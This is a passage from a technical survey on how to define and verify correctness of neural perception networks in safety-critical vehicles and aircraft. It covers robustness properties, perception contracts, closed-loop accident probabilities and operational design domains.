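Many perception tasks have no convenient S, g and λ, so researchers often verify properties that don't require them. *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, by Seshia, Desai and colleagues, classifies the properties from earlier work. Five of them compare the network's outputs with one another. In the formulas below, ≈ means "close enough", β is a limit on the size of a change, and ⪯ is an ordering such as "no greater than". R(s) is the image rendered from the state s, so R corresponds to an observation process with one image per state.

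| Property | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Local robustness | For one fixed image x₀ and all x: if dist(x, x₀) < β, then f(x) ≈ f(x₀) | Slight noise on one road image barely changes the estimated offset |
| Global robustness | For all x and x′: if dist(x, x′) < β, then f(x) ≈ f(x′) | The same holds for noise on any image |
| Semantic invariance | For all x and x′ in the same group: f(x) = f(x′) | A car detector gives the same answer wherever the car is in the picture |
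| Monotonicity | For all x and x′: if x ⪯ x′, then f(x) ⪯ f(x′) | A higher income never turns a loan approval into a refusal |
| Semantic robustness | For all s and s′: if s ≈ s′, then f(R(s)) ≈ f(R(s′)) | Moving the camera by a centimetre barely changes the estimated offset |

Properties like these make up much of the 2026 competition. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark from Collins Aerospace with networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft components. Its properties include robustness and monotonicity around given sensor readings. Another benchmark concerns a camera in a room. The network must keep the right label, out of 20, when the camera moves or turns slightly, for example by up to a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025°.

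A network that returns an offset of 0 and an angle of 0° for every image is locally and globally robust, invariant and semantically robust, because its output never changes. It is also monotonic, since equal outputs satisfy the ordering. But at the edges of the covered range, its error reaches 40 units (two metres) in offset and 60° in angle. A useful network must change its output when the camera moves, so stability alone is not evidence that it is correct.

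For a classifier, global robustness can rule out every useful network. Suppose that ≈ means "the same label" and that β is larger than a change of one grey level in one pixel. A series of such changes can turn any image into any other. The label must stay the same at each step, so the classifier must give every possible image the same label. The property makes sense only over a restricted set of images, or for outputs that may change gradually.

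A definition of local robustness can take the correct label into account. In one version from Seshia and colleagues, the network must avoid a set of forbidden outputs around x₀, such as every label except the correct one. A network that always gives the same answer then fails wherever that answer is wrong. However, this version still relies on the assumption that the correct label at x₀ is also correct for the neighbouring images. Huang and colleagues explicitly assume that a person would give the same label to every image in a region that the user supplies around the original image.

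For a continuous quantity, the missing step is easy to see. Let y₀ be the true value at x₀, and y the true value at a nearby image x. Then

*|f(x) − y| ≤ |f(x) − f(x₀)| + |f(x₀) − y₀| + |y₀ − y|.*

A robustness proof bounds the first term on the right, and the label at x₀ determines the second. If the output changes by at most 0.5 units, the error at x₀ is 1 unit, and the truth changes by at most 0.2 units, then the error at x is at most 1.7 units. The 0.2 bound requires knowing which camera positions can produce the images in the region, so a robustness proof can establish correctness only when combined with something like S and g.

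### Using people as the reference

Seshia and colleagues repeat an objection from earlier papers that a formal specification is "very hard, if not impossible" to write for a task that imitates human perception. They point out that the surrounding system is easier to specify. An emergency braking system, for example, must keep a moving car more than some minimum distance from any obstacle. This requirement is precise for the car, but it does not directly define what the network must output for a given image.

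Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, measure what people can do and require the network to match it. Their principle is that a change to an image should not affect the network's decision if it does not affect a person's. They first measure the size of the change, which is 0 if people cannot see it or if it improves the picture. Otherwise it is 1 minus a standard image-quality score that estimates how much of the original visual information remains.

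About 2,000 people then took part in an experiment in which they saw images for 200 milliseconds each and decided whether each one showed a car. The researchers altered the images in eight ways, including frost, blur and changes in brightness, and used 1,000 pairs of original and altered images for each kind of change. Five people judged each image. From their answers, the researchers estimated how large each kind of change could be before human performance dropped significantly. For frost, the threshold was 0.84 for accuracy and 0.91 for giving the same answer as for the original image.

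These thresholds lead to two requirements. The network's accuracy on images altered up to the first threshold must be at least as high as on the originals. Its answers must also be as consistent on images altered up to the second threshold as on images with the smallest changes. Testers can check this second requirement without labels.

None of the 13 image classifiers that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, but this partly reflects the strictness of the test. Under added noise, the accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used network, fell by an estimated 0.45 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.61. A network passed only if its estimated drop plus 1.645 standard deviations was zero or less, so with that standard deviation, even a network with an estimated drop of zero would have failed. Other failures were clearer. One network lost 8 percentage points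 under changes in contrast.

Both requirements concern averages over a distribution of images, and the researchers check them by sampling. A network can meet them and still fail on a particular image with light frost. Both requirements also compare the network's results on altered images only with its own results on the originals. A classifier that always answers "car" is perfectly consistent, and its accuracy does not fall as long as the altered images contain the same share of cars as the originals. Developers therefore need a separate requirement for accuracy on the original images.

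The thresholds also depend on the kind of image. The accuracy threshold for frost was 0.84 on ordinary photographs but 0.61 on the tiny images in another data set. Hu and colleagues say thresholds can be reused for images with the same characteristics, such as road scenes from one area taken with cameras of the same resolution and quality. A carmaker would need new experiments for a different camera. It might also question whether a 200-millisecond glance is the right standard for a driver.

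### Specifications written in words

Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, let experts write specifications in terms of concepts that people understand. One of their examples is

*predict(truck) implies wheels > ears.*

Whenever the network answers "truck", the concept "wheels" must be stronger in the image than the concept "ears". Verifying this requires a mathematical definition of a concept's strength, which Mangal and colleagues base on CLIP, an existing model trained on pictures with captions. CLIP turns pictures and sentences into lists of 512 numbers. The strength of a concept is the similarity between the image's list and the average of the lists for captions that mention the concept, such as "a photo of a metallic object".

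Running a verifier on CLIP's whole image network would take too much computation. The researchers instead learn a linear formula that translates the internal representation of the network under test into CLIP's. They then need to analyse only the last layer of the network, and each check takes a few seconds at most.

The proof is sound only for the meaning that CLIP and the formula give to each concept. In one example, the network mistook a plane for a ship, while CLIP classified the original image correctly. But CLIP's classifier also returned "ship" when it was given the translated version of the network's representation. The concept strengths come from the same translated representation, so they can repeat the network's mistake. Verifying a specification of this kind can show that an answer is consistent with the network's internal representation, but not that the representation matches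 the scene.

The input condition is also uncertain. Most possible arrays of pixels do not resemble any photograph, and Mangal and colleagues note that nobody knows exactly how to describe the realistic ones. They approximate the set of realistic images using the ranges of internal values the network produced on available images. These ranges may leave out some realistic images and include combinations of values that no photograph would produce.

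### Boxes and keypoints

An object detector returns many candidate boxes, each with a position, a label and a confidence score, so defining correctness requires choosing which boxes to check. The detection benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe uses a small version of YOLOv2 on 52 × 52 pixel images. The network returns five boxes for each cell of a 13 × 13 grid, or 845 in total. For every permitted change to the image, at least one box must still predict the same object with a confidence above a set threshold.

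This rule addresses missed objects. It sets no minimum for how closely the box must fit, and it allows any number of boxes where there is no object. An emergency braking system might also need a limit on these false detections, since one could stop the car in fast traffic.

Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024), in *Verification for Object Detection*, use a stricter rule for a network that locates a runway from an approaching aircraft. They measure the overlap between the predicted box and the true one by their intersection over union (IoU):

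*IoU = shared area / (predicted area + true area − shared area).*

In the worked example, the boxes have areas of 6 and 9 and share an area of 1, so their intersection over union (IoU) is 1/14. Identical boxes score 1, and boxes that do not touch score 0. The specification requires the box with the highest confidence to keep an IoU of at least t with the true box under every permitted change in noise, brightness or contrast.

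The experiments use an IoU threshold of t = 0.5. If a predicted box of width w has the right size but is shifted sideways by a distance h, the IoU is (w − h)/(w + h), which is at least 0.5 when h is at most w/3. A box 60 pixels wide can therefore be shifted sideways by 20 pixels and still count as correct. Whether an aircraft can tolerate that error depends on how the rest of the system uses the box.

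Cohen and colleagues assume that the permitted changes do not move the true box. This is reasonable for changes in brightness, which leave the runway in the same place in the image. The assumption would fail if the camera turned, and the specification would then have to define the true box's new position.

Some systems need several outputs to be right together. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (Luo and Liu, 2026) studies a network that finds 23 keypoints on a parked aircraft. A separate calculation then estimates the aircraft's position and orientation relative to the camera from these points. Earlier verification work set a separate limit on each keypoint's error, but errors in different keypoints can cancel out or reinforce one another.

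For example, suppose two keypoints have errors of a and b pixels, and the final result depends only on the average of the errors, which must be within 1 pixel of zero. The joint condition is |a + b| ≤ 2. If each keypoint instead has the same separate limit, the largest limit that guarantees the joint condition is 1 pixel. Errors of 3 and −3 average to zero, so they don't affect the result, but the separate limits reject them.

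Luo and Liu write the joint condition for all 46 coordinate errors as a set of linear inequalities, derived from limits on the final estimate of 10° for each rotation, 4 metres in two directions and 20 metres in the third. In one experiment, the verifier had to cover every blend of an original image and a copy with a person, vehicle or other object pasted beside the aircraft. With the full limits, the joint method proved 199 of 200 cases and the earlier method 95. With the limits halved, the joint method proved 196 of 198 and the earlier method none.

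Whether a proof succeeds can therefore depend on how the engineer writes Q. When the limits were tightened to a tenth of their original values, however, the joint method proved only 10 of 97 cases, although random sampling found no violation in 86 of the 97. The inequalities also come from a linear approximation, so a proof about the keypoints guarantees the limits on position and orientation only as far as the approximation is accurate.

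### How much of the objection remains

The objection that Seshia and colleagues report is much weaker when the right answer is a physical fact. An aircraft's position relative to a runway does not depend on what anyone sees in the picture, so λ is easy to write. The same is true of much that a car needs to know, such as whether a person is standing less than 30 metres ahead. But the set of covered images is hard to define for that question. Under Yang and Rinard's definition, S would have to include every kind of person, clothing, posture and background, and g would have to reproduce how each of them looks to the camera. The road camera avoids this problem because only two numbers can change.

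The objection is stronger when human judgement is the only source of the right answer, such as when a network must decide whether a cartoon shows a dog. The methods above then rely on substitutes: one annotator's label, the average performance of a group of people, or a second network trained on captions. These substitutes can reveal faults, and a developer is better off with them than with accuracy alone, but none supports the claim that the network gives the right answer on every image a person could judge.

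### What the definition must record

Two people can call the same network "correct" and mean different things. To prevent this, a definition has to specify the states it covers, the sensor model, the source of ground truth, the tolerance, how ambiguous inputs are treated, and whether the network may abstain. The road network and the runway detector differ on most of these points.

| Choice | Yang and Rinard's road network | Cohen and colleagues' runway detector |
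|---|---|---|
| Covered states | All offsets from −40 to 40 units and angles from −60° to 60°, on one straight road | 40 synthetic images of one airport in clear weather, with small changes to each |
| Sensor model | A ray-tracing program that gives one image per position | Stored images with changes in noise, brightness or contrast |
| Source of the truth | The simulated camera position | The runway's box in the unchanged image |
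| Tolerance | Left open; the proof finds the smallest bound it can | An IoU of at least 0.5 |
| Ambiguous inputs | The furthest compatible answer counts | Each changed image keeps the box of its original |
| Permission to abstain | No | No |

Leaving the tolerance open is useful for research, because it shows how good a guarantee the method can provide. For a particular vehicle, engineers should set the tolerance before they see the result. Otherwise they may be tempted to accept whatever bound the verifier proves.

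If the network may abstain, the output condition becomes "the network abstains, or e(x) ≤ τ". A network that abstains on every image would satisfy this, so the definition must also specify when the network must answer. For a single quantity, an answer within tolerance exists exactly when the values in T(x) span no more than 2τ. The definition could require an answer for all such images, but at a span of exactly 2τ only the midpoint is acceptable, and a trained network will almost never output it exactly. Requiring an answer only when the span is at most τ would leave a margin of at least τ/2 on either side of the midpoint.

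## Deriving the perception requirement from the safety of the whole system

A definition of correctness for a perception network needs an error tolerance. The choice of tolerance has to be justified by the system that uses the network's output, because nothing in the network itself justifies a particular number. Engineers can first define safety for the whole vehicle and then work out which perception errors the rest of the vehicle can handle safely.

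Seshia and colleagues' requirement for emergency braking has the form

*always (speed > 0 implies distance > D),*

where the distance is the gap between the car and the nearest obstacle. Suppose D is 2 metres and the car travels at 14 metres per second, about 50 km/h. If the brakes take off 7 metres per second every second, the car stops in 14²/(2 × 7) = 14 metres, so it must start braking at least 16 metres from the obstacle. A controller that brakes when the estimated distance falls to 20 metres can therefore absorb an overestimate of up to 4 metres, ignoring any delay in the brakes. At 20 metres per second the car needs almost 29 metres to stop, and the same controller fails even with perfect perception. It makes sense to check for this before asking anything of the network.

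This requirement permits underestimates, which only make the car brake early, so engineers still need a separate limit on false detections. They also need an assumption about how other road users behave, since no network can prevent a violation when someone steps out one metre in front of the car.

### How much error a lane-keeping controller can absorb

A lane-keeping system acts on a new estimate many times a second, and each error changes the position from which it takes the next image. Let x now stand for the vehicle's offset from the lane centre, and let the network's estimate be x + d, where d is the error. Before the next image, the controller removes a fraction k of the estimated offset. The next offset is then

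*x − k(x + d) = (1 − k)x − kd.*

The vehicle must stay within a distance M of the lane centre. The next offset is at most (1 − k)|x| + k|d| in size, so it is enough that

*|d| ≤ (M − (1 − k)|x|)/k.*

If the vehicle starts within M of the lane centre and every error satisfies this condition, it stays within that distance. With M = 1 metre and k = 0.3, the permitted error is 3.33 metres at the lane centre, 2.17 metres at an offset of half a metre and 1 metre at the edge. A uniform limit of 1 metre would also keep the vehicle safe, but it would rule out networks whose larger errors occur only near the centre and do no harm there.

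The direction of the error matters too. At the right-hand edge, the vehicle leaves the lane if the estimate is more than 1 metre too far left. The estimate can safely be up to 5.67 metres too far right, because that error only makes the controller steer harder towards the other side of the lane.

Average accuracy does not determine whether a network meets such a requirement. A network that is always wrong by 0.9 metres keeps this vehicle in its lane. Another network might be exact everywhere except at the right-hand edge, where its estimate is 2 metres too far left. If 1% of the test images come from that edge, its average error is 2 centimetres, but a vehicle at the edge has a next offset of 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3 metres.

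The same calculation applies to Yang and Rinard's bounds. A car 1.8 metres wide in the 2.5-metre lane of their simulated road has 35 centimetres to spare on each side, so M is 0.35 metres. Their proof limits the offset error to 63 centimetres, and the largest error they found was 46 centimetres, so the network fails a uniform limit of 35 centimetres. But with k = 0.3, the controller can tolerate an error of 46 centimetres anywhere within 30 centimetres of the lane centre. Whether the network is good enough therefore depends on where its large errors occur, which a single worst-case figure does not show.

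### Contracts between perception and control

Real controllers also take account of heading, speed and steering limits, so the permitted errors can no longer be worked out in one line of algebra. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) gives a general method. It starts with a controller already proved safe under perfect perception. The proof uses an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves, such as |x| ≤ M in the lane example. A perception contract is a set of pairs, each consisting of a true value and an estimate. For every pair in the set, the invariant must still hold after the controller acts on the estimate. The paper proves that the whole system is safe if the network's estimates satisfy the contract in every state the system can reach, and if the model of the vehicle and its surroundings allows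 for everything the real ones can do.

The main case study is a simulated electric vehicle in a 4-metre lane. It travels at about 2.8 metres per second and updates its steering 20 times a second, using lane lines that a network called LaneNet finds in the camera image. The invariant combines the offset x in metres and the heading angle ψ in radians into one number, V = √(x² + ψ²), which must never increase. The vehicle starts within 1.2 metres of the lane centre and within 15° of the lane's direction, so V starts at no more than 1.23. As long as V does not grow, the vehicle cannot reach the lane boundary, 2 metres from the centre.

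No real network can satisfy this invariant near the centre. In the simpler lane example, requiring that the offset never grow limits the error to |x|, which is 1 metre at the edge, 1 centimetre when the vehicle is 1 centimetre off centre, and zero at the centre. This makes the requirement strictest where errors matter least. Astorga and colleagues therefore allowed V to increase as long as it stayed below 1. This weaker condition still keeps the vehicle in the lane, and the apparent failures near the centre disappeared. When a network fails a derived requirement, engineers should check whether the proof uses a stricter condition than safety requires.

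Hsieh, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, had met the same problem with this vehicle. They divided its offsets and headings into as many as 160 regions and fitted a linear formula in each to predict the network's typical estimate from the true value. This accounts for any systematic bias. They then computed the largest radius around the typical estimate within which every estimate preserves the invariant. With the finest division, more than 90% of the network's estimates fell within the safe radius in several regions, but the share was low in others, including those near the centre, where the radius shrinks towards zero. The share rose when they tested only on two-lane roads instead of a mix of three road types. They warn against reading it as the probability that the vehicle is safe, because it depends on how they sampled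 the images.

A radius treats errors in all directions alike, even though some are much less dangerous than others. Astorga and colleagues' contracts can follow the shape of the safe set more closely because they are decision trees that test combinations of the true and estimated values. One program builds a tree that includes every safe pair of these values the network produced on a set of sample images. An optimisation program then searches the tree for a pair that would break the invariant. If it finds one, the first program builds a new tree that excludes it, and the search repeats.

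The final check was not always a complete proof. Because of rounding and approximations, the optimisation program sometimes returned only false counterexamples, pairs that the contract already excluded. Astorga and colleagues accepted the contract in these cases but acknowledged that, technically, they had not proved it safe.

The vehicle was not safe everywhere. When it was near the edge of the road and pointing away from the lane centre, LaneNet often failed and the controller drove it off the road. The contracts for those regions cover only the images on which the network did well enough. They show a developer where perception needs to improve, but they do not assure the safety of a vehicle in such a position.

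### Working backwards from an accident

Engineers can also derive a perception requirement from the controller and the vehicle alone, before anyone has trained a network. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) presents one for an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. The system's network, TaxiNet, uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading angle. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centreline and not turn more than 35° away from it.

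The simplest version of the model used by Păsăreanu and colleagues has three positions (left, centre and right) and three headings (left, straight and right), which makes nine possible estimates. The controller can go straight, turn left or turn right. They first confirmed that the system is safe when every estimate is correct. They then let the estimates be arbitrarily wrong and worked backwards from the accidents to find the estimates that cause them. Ruling out those estimates gives the weakest assumption about the network that guarantees safety. The modelled aircraft is guaranteed to avoid accidents if and only if its network satisfies this assumption.

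The number of harmless estimates depends heavily on where the aircraft is:

| True state of the aircraft | Safe estimates, out of nine |
|---|---|
| In the centre, pointing straight | 9 |
| In the centre, pointing left or right | 6 |
| Left or right of centre, pointing straight | 6 |
| Left of centre and pointing left, or right of centre and pointing right | 3 |

An aircraft in the centre and pointing straight can remain safe after any single estimate, provided that the next ones are good enough. If it is on the right and pointing right, only a left turn is safe. Three estimates lead the controller to turn left, including one that wrongly places the aircraft in the centre and one that wrongly has it pointing straight. Testers can check a network's answers against these lists of safe estimates, and would then accept some answers that an ordinary accuracy test counts as errors.

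The method also works with finer divisions. Using 101 position intervals and three headings gives 303 possible estimates, and the computation took 82 seconds. The resulting assumption had 301 states, compared with 92,709 for the model of the controller and aircraft.

During operation the true position is unknown, so Păsăreanu and colleagues derived a second assumption that refers only to the sequence of estimates. A monitor can check this assumption and stop the aircraft when the sequence becomes unsafe. In the model, the estimates determine the commands and each command moves the aircraft in exactly one way, so the estimates determine the position. A gust of wind or a slippery surface would break that link. The calculated probability that the estimates violate the assumption, causing the monitor to stop the aircraft, approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate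 network.

### From error rates to the probability of an accident

A developer may want to know how often a flawed network would cause an accident, instead of whether it ever could. For the same taxiing system, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, calculated this from a confusion matrix, a table of how often each true value leads to each estimate. They used 11,108 labelled images and five positions across the taxiway:

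| True position (images) | Estimated far left | Left | Centre | Right | Far right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far left (398) | 25% | 36% | 38% | 0 | 0 |
| Left (2,693) | 0.4% | 37% | 63% | 0.1% | 0 |
| Centre (4,084) | 0 | 1% | 84% | 15% | 0 |
| Right (3,304) | 0 | 0.1% | 34% | 66% | 0.2% |
| Far right (629) | 0 | 0 | 24% | 40% | 36% |

The network identified the position correctly in 62% of all images, but in only 25% and 36% of those from the two edges. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that this is because most of the training runs followed the centreline. The network is therefore least accurate at the edges, where the controller can tolerate the least error.

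The percentages become the probabilities in a Markov chain, a model in which the current state alone determines the probability of each next state. The aircraft's true state gives the probability of each estimate, the estimate determines the command, and the command determines the next state. The program PRISM then computes the probability of an accident within a given number of steps. The computation for 30 steps took less than a tenth of a second.

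The probability of an accident in a single step can be calculated by hand. If the aircraft is on the far left and pointing left, only a right turn is safe. The controller fails to turn right only when the network estimates that the aircraft is both in the centre (probability 0.382) and pointing straight (0.043). Păsăreanu and colleagues treat errors in position and heading as independent, so the probability of an accident in the next step is 0.382 × 0.043, or about 1.6%.

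An aircraft on the far right and pointing right needs to turn left. If the network places it in the centre (probability 0.24), the controller makes the wrong move whenever the estimated heading is not "right" (probability 0.484). If the network places it on the right or far right (0.76), the controller makes the wrong move only when the estimated heading is "left" (0.107). The probability of an accident is therefore 0.24 × 0.484 + 0.76 × 0.107, or about 20%. This is twelve times the figure for the left edge, although the network estimates position more accurately on the far right. The difference comes mainly from the heading, which the network estimates correctly in 96% of images when the aircraft points left but in only 52% when it points right.

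These probabilities come from a finite sample, so Păsăreanu and colleagues also computed confidence intervals for the chance of an accident. Their program could not compute the intervals for more than four steps within two hours. They also left out every transition that never appeared in the data. None of the 398 images from the far left produced an estimate of "right" or "far right", but by the 3/n rule the true rate could still be as high as about 0.75%. Such an error can make the controller steer off the taxiway, so leaving it out makes the system look safer than the data justify.

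A confusion matrix is also vulnerable to distribution shift. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) gives separate matrices for TaxiNet in bright and dark conditions. In bright conditions, the network classified 964 images of a centred, straight aircraft correctly and mistook 44 for an aircraft turned to one side. In the dark, it classified 499 correctly and made that mistake 621 times. A night-time risk calculation based on the bright matrix would therefore be badly misleading. Pasareanu, in *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, calls this kind of calculation an average-case analysis and argues that a system should at least be safe in the average case. Failing the analysis is thus a reasonable ground for rejecting a system, but passing it is a weak basis for approval.

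### Errors that last for several images

The Markov chain draws a new error at every step, independently of the last one, but in real video an error can persist over many similar frames.

In the lane example, an error of 3 metres at the lane centre is within the permitted 3.33 metres and moves the vehicle by 0.9 metres. If the next estimate has the same error, the vehicle ends up 1.53 metres from the centre, well outside the limit. A constant error eventually moves the vehicle off centre by the size of the error. If the errors are instead independent with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the standard deviation of the offset settles at kσ/√(1 − (1 − k)²), or only 0.42σ, because later corrections partly cancel earlier errors.

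The effect on the accident rate can be even larger. Suppose the estimate is wrong by 3 metres, always to the same side, in 1% of images and exact in the rest. If one such error occurs when the vehicle is at the lane centre, a second within the next six images takes it out of the lane. If the errors are independent, about 6% of them are followed by another that soon. If they come in runs of two or more, every run takes the vehicle out of the lane, although the confusion matrix is the same in both cases.

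A perception contract does not have this weakness, because it makes no assumption about how often errors occur or whether they are related. After the first error, the vehicle is 0.9 metres from the centre and the permitted error is only 1.23 metres, so a second error of 3 metres violates the contract. The weakness remains only in estimates of how likely violations are. The survey *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) notes that many methods still treat each image separately, and it leaves probabilistic models of successive images to future work.

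### What verifiers can prove about a closed loop

Once a contract has replaced the camera and the network, engineers can use established tools to check the remaining system. Many of these tools compute a reachable set, which contains every state the system could reach. Verifying a closed loop, in which each output affects the next input, is harder than verifying a network on its own, because any overestimate in one step carries over into the next.

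ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition, tests such tools on systems in which a neural network is the controller. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest results for four tools and 12 benchmarks. One benchmark resembles the braking requirement. A car follows another that suddenly slows down, and for the next five seconds it must stay at least 10 metres plus 1.4 seconds' travel behind. All four tools proved this in 0.12 to 3.2 seconds, although one assumed that the controller reacts continuously instead of every tenth of a second.

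The organisers reused the 2025 benchmarks, and the tools proved or disproved essentially the same ones as before, some of them much faster. A spacecraft-docking benchmark, in which the speed limit depends on the distance to the other craft, again went unsolved. Simulations suggested that its controller works, but one tool could not prove anything because its computed set of possible states grew too large.

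These networks receive the vehicle's state directly instead of processing images. They have at most about 1,000 neurons and 12 inputs, whereas a single colour image for TaxiNet contains 216,000 numbers. The competition therefore shows how well tools can handle control, but almost nothing about how well they can handle perception.

### Whether the network satisfies its contract

The safety of the whole system still depends on the network's estimates satisfying the contract. Astorga and colleagues say that nobody can prove they do, because there is no formal description of which images belong to which true state. Mitra and colleagues agree that network verifiers cannot check a perception contract, because the contract relates the estimate to the true state, while the network's input is an image.

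This is too pessimistic for cases like the simulated road, where Yang and Rinard's observation process relates the system's state to the camera image. A verifier could then try to prove that the network satisfies the contract rather than a fixed tolerance. For the taxiing network, researchers have trained an image generator that can play a similar role, to the extent that its images match the real camera's.

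Without such a link, developers can only measure how often the network satisfies the contract, so the limits of testing apply again. Hsieh and colleagues collected at least 300 images per region to fit their formulas, but even an error-free test of that size could not rule out violations on 1% of a region's images. The measurements also require the true position, which a simulator provides directly but a real vehicle can provide only with extra instruments.

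If the network does not satisfy the contract, developers can improve the network, change the controller so that it tolerates larger errors, or restrict the conditions in which the system may operate. Mitra and colleagues describe a procedure for the last option, which starts with a wide range of conditions and narrows it until the network's measured errors fit a contract that keeps the system safe. Researchers working on automated landing have used this procedure to find suitable ranges of ambient light and sun angle.

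## Describing the conditions in which the network will operate

An operational design domain (ODD) is a statement of the conditions a system is designed for. As part of an ODD, for example, a developer might permit automated landings only at certain sun angles. Developers often want one ODD to specify where the system may operate, what data to collect and which inputs a proof covers, but these three can differ a good deal.

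Suppose a carmaker permits lane-keeping in daylight whenever the road camera is 18 to 32 units to the right of the centreline, which keeps a car 1.8 metres wide inside its lane. The data must also cover positions outside that band, because a gust of wind can push the car there and the network must still estimate the offset correctly. Yang and Rinard's proof covers offsets from −40 to 40 units, a wider range that includes the oncoming lane, where the carmaker does not permit the system to drive. But their simulated road has no shadows, rain or faded paint, all of which occur on real roads in daylight, so the proof covers far fewer road and weather conditions than the carmaker permits.

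How often a condition occurs matters for the data but not for the permission or the proof. A permission either includes a condition or doesn't, and a proof treats a state that occurs once a year the same as one that occurs every minute. Differences of this kind do no harm if the developers record them. Otherwise, someone may read "straight roads in daylight" in the permission and assume that the proof covers the same conditions.

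### Factors, ranges and units

Describing the operating conditions starts with a list of factors, which the international standard ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), arranges in a hierarchy with three main branches. Scenery includes lane geometry, road surface, signs, junctions and roadworks. Environmental conditions include weather, airborne particles, light and radio connectivity. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself. The standard applies mainly to systems that drive themselves under limited conditions, since a vehicle that could drive anywhere would have an unlimited operational design domain (ODD).

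This hierarchy has no top-level branch for the camera's own condition, although that condition affects every image. In Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning (2024), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) suggests adding sensor factors, such as brightness, contrast and blur caused by vibration.

Each factor then needs a range and a unit. ISO 34503 calls for objective boundaries, and "light rain" is not one. An engineer could replace it with "at most 2.5 millimetres an hour", but the limit also needs a suitably short averaging period. If 0.4 millimetres falls in one minute and the next nine are dry, the ten-minute average is 2.4 millimetres an hour, which is within the limit. Yet during the first minute the camera was exposed to rain falling at 24 millimetres an hour. Averaging over one minute would put that downpour outside the limit.

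Rain affects an image in ways that even a good measure of rainfall does not capture. Drops on the glass distort part of the view, and a wet road reflects the sky even after the rain has stopped. "Light rain in daylight" therefore breaks down into several factors. The limits below are illustrative, and a real team would have to derive them from the errors that the rest of the vehicle can tolerate.

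| Factor | Measure | Permitted range | How the car could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | Millimetres an hour, over one minute | 0 to 2.5 | Rain sensor, roughly |
| Water on the road | Depth in millimetres | 0 to 0.5 | Often no sensor |
| Light | Lux at the road surface | 1,000 to 100,000 | Light sensor, roughly |
| Drops on the glass | Share of the image they cover | 0 to 1% | The image itself |
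| Lane width | Metres | 2.4 to 2.6 | Map |
| Vehicle ahead | Distance in metres | At least 20 | Radar |

ISO 34503 also allows exclusions and conditional statements. The engineer might exclude tunnels and roadworks and limit speed to 60 km/h when the rain rate is above zero.

### Dependencies and impossible combinations

Some combinations of permitted values cannot occur, and excluding them reduces the testing needed. However, it is easy to exclude combinations that can occur. For example, rain can fall while the sun is low and bright, though someone might rule this out as implausible, and low sun on a wet road can produce severe glare.

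In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) remove a combination of operating conditions only if they can show that it is infeasible or not critical. They distinguish between dependencies that follow from physics and those that engineers have to estimate from data. An estimated dependency can show that a combination is rare, but leaving out rare combinations weakens the coverage claim, and the certification authority would have to agree to the omission.

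Stefani and colleagues use VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, as their example. It receives five quantities instead of images: the height difference between two aircraft, the vertical speed of each, the time until they are closest, and the previous advisory. Dividing these into bins gives 100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9 = 55,296,000 combinations. They reduced this to 192,000 by keeping the intruder's vertical speed fixed and ignoring the previous advisory.

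Two physical rules then cut the number of combinations to 76,416. The first removes height differences too large to close in the time left. An aircraft that climbs or descends at no more than 3,200 feet a minute can close at most 533 feet in ten seconds, and a near collision means coming within 100 feet, so a height difference above 633 feet with ten seconds left cannot lead to one. The second rule removes combinations in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically.

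Stefani and colleagues say that no safety-relevant combination is lost, but this depends on assumptions the description has to include. If the intruder can also climb or descend at 3,200 feet a minute, the height limit at ten seconds rises to 1,167 feet. The rule about aircraft moving apart is harder to defend, because an aircraft that is below the intruder and descending stays out of danger only if it keeps descending, and a faulty network could advise it to climb.

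### Frequencies and scenario languages

Data collection also requires an estimate of how often each condition occurs. Seshia and colleagues recommend stating such assumptions in probabilistic programming languages. Some of the same researchers developed one of these languages, Scenic, to describe scenes for simulators.

A Scenic program lists the objects in a scene and can give a distribution, instead of a fixed value, for each position, heading or other property. It can also include requirements, for example that a parked car must be visible to the camera. The software samples scenes at random and discards any that break a requirement. A simulator then turns each accepted scene into an image.

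For the road camera, a program might draw the offset from a normal distribution with a mean of 25 units, the centre of the right-hand lane, and a standard deviation of 3 units. About 2% of the scenes, or 200 in 10,000, would lie outside the permitted band of 18 to 32 units. About 1 scene in 30,000 would lie beyond 37 units. A test on 10,000 scenes would probably include none that far out, whereas a proof over the whole range would cover them all.

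Requirements also change how often other conditions occur. Suppose the road is wet in 30% of scenes and the sun is low in 20%, independently, and the engineers exclude scenes with both. The software then discards 6% of the scenes. Wet roads make up 24 of the remaining 94 percentage points, so their share falls from 30% to 25.5%. The excluded scenes still occur on real roads, and the car has to recognise them and stop using the system.

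A scenario language makes assumptions explicit so that other people can read and criticise them, but they can still be wrong. Somebody must find out how often roads are wet, for example, and any factor missing from both the program and the simulator stays the same in every scene.

### What aviation guidance asks for

EASA separates the operational domain of a whole system from the operational design domain (ODD) of its machine-learning component. The ODD is more detailed, and developers should trace its factors back to the system's domain where they can. A factor's range may be narrower in the ODD, for instance with stricter weather limits, if the network performs well enough only within that range. The rest of the system must then handle the excluded conditions. In exceptional cases the range may be wider than the system's, because training beyond the system's limits can improve performance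 within them. The range of one factor may also depend on the value of another.

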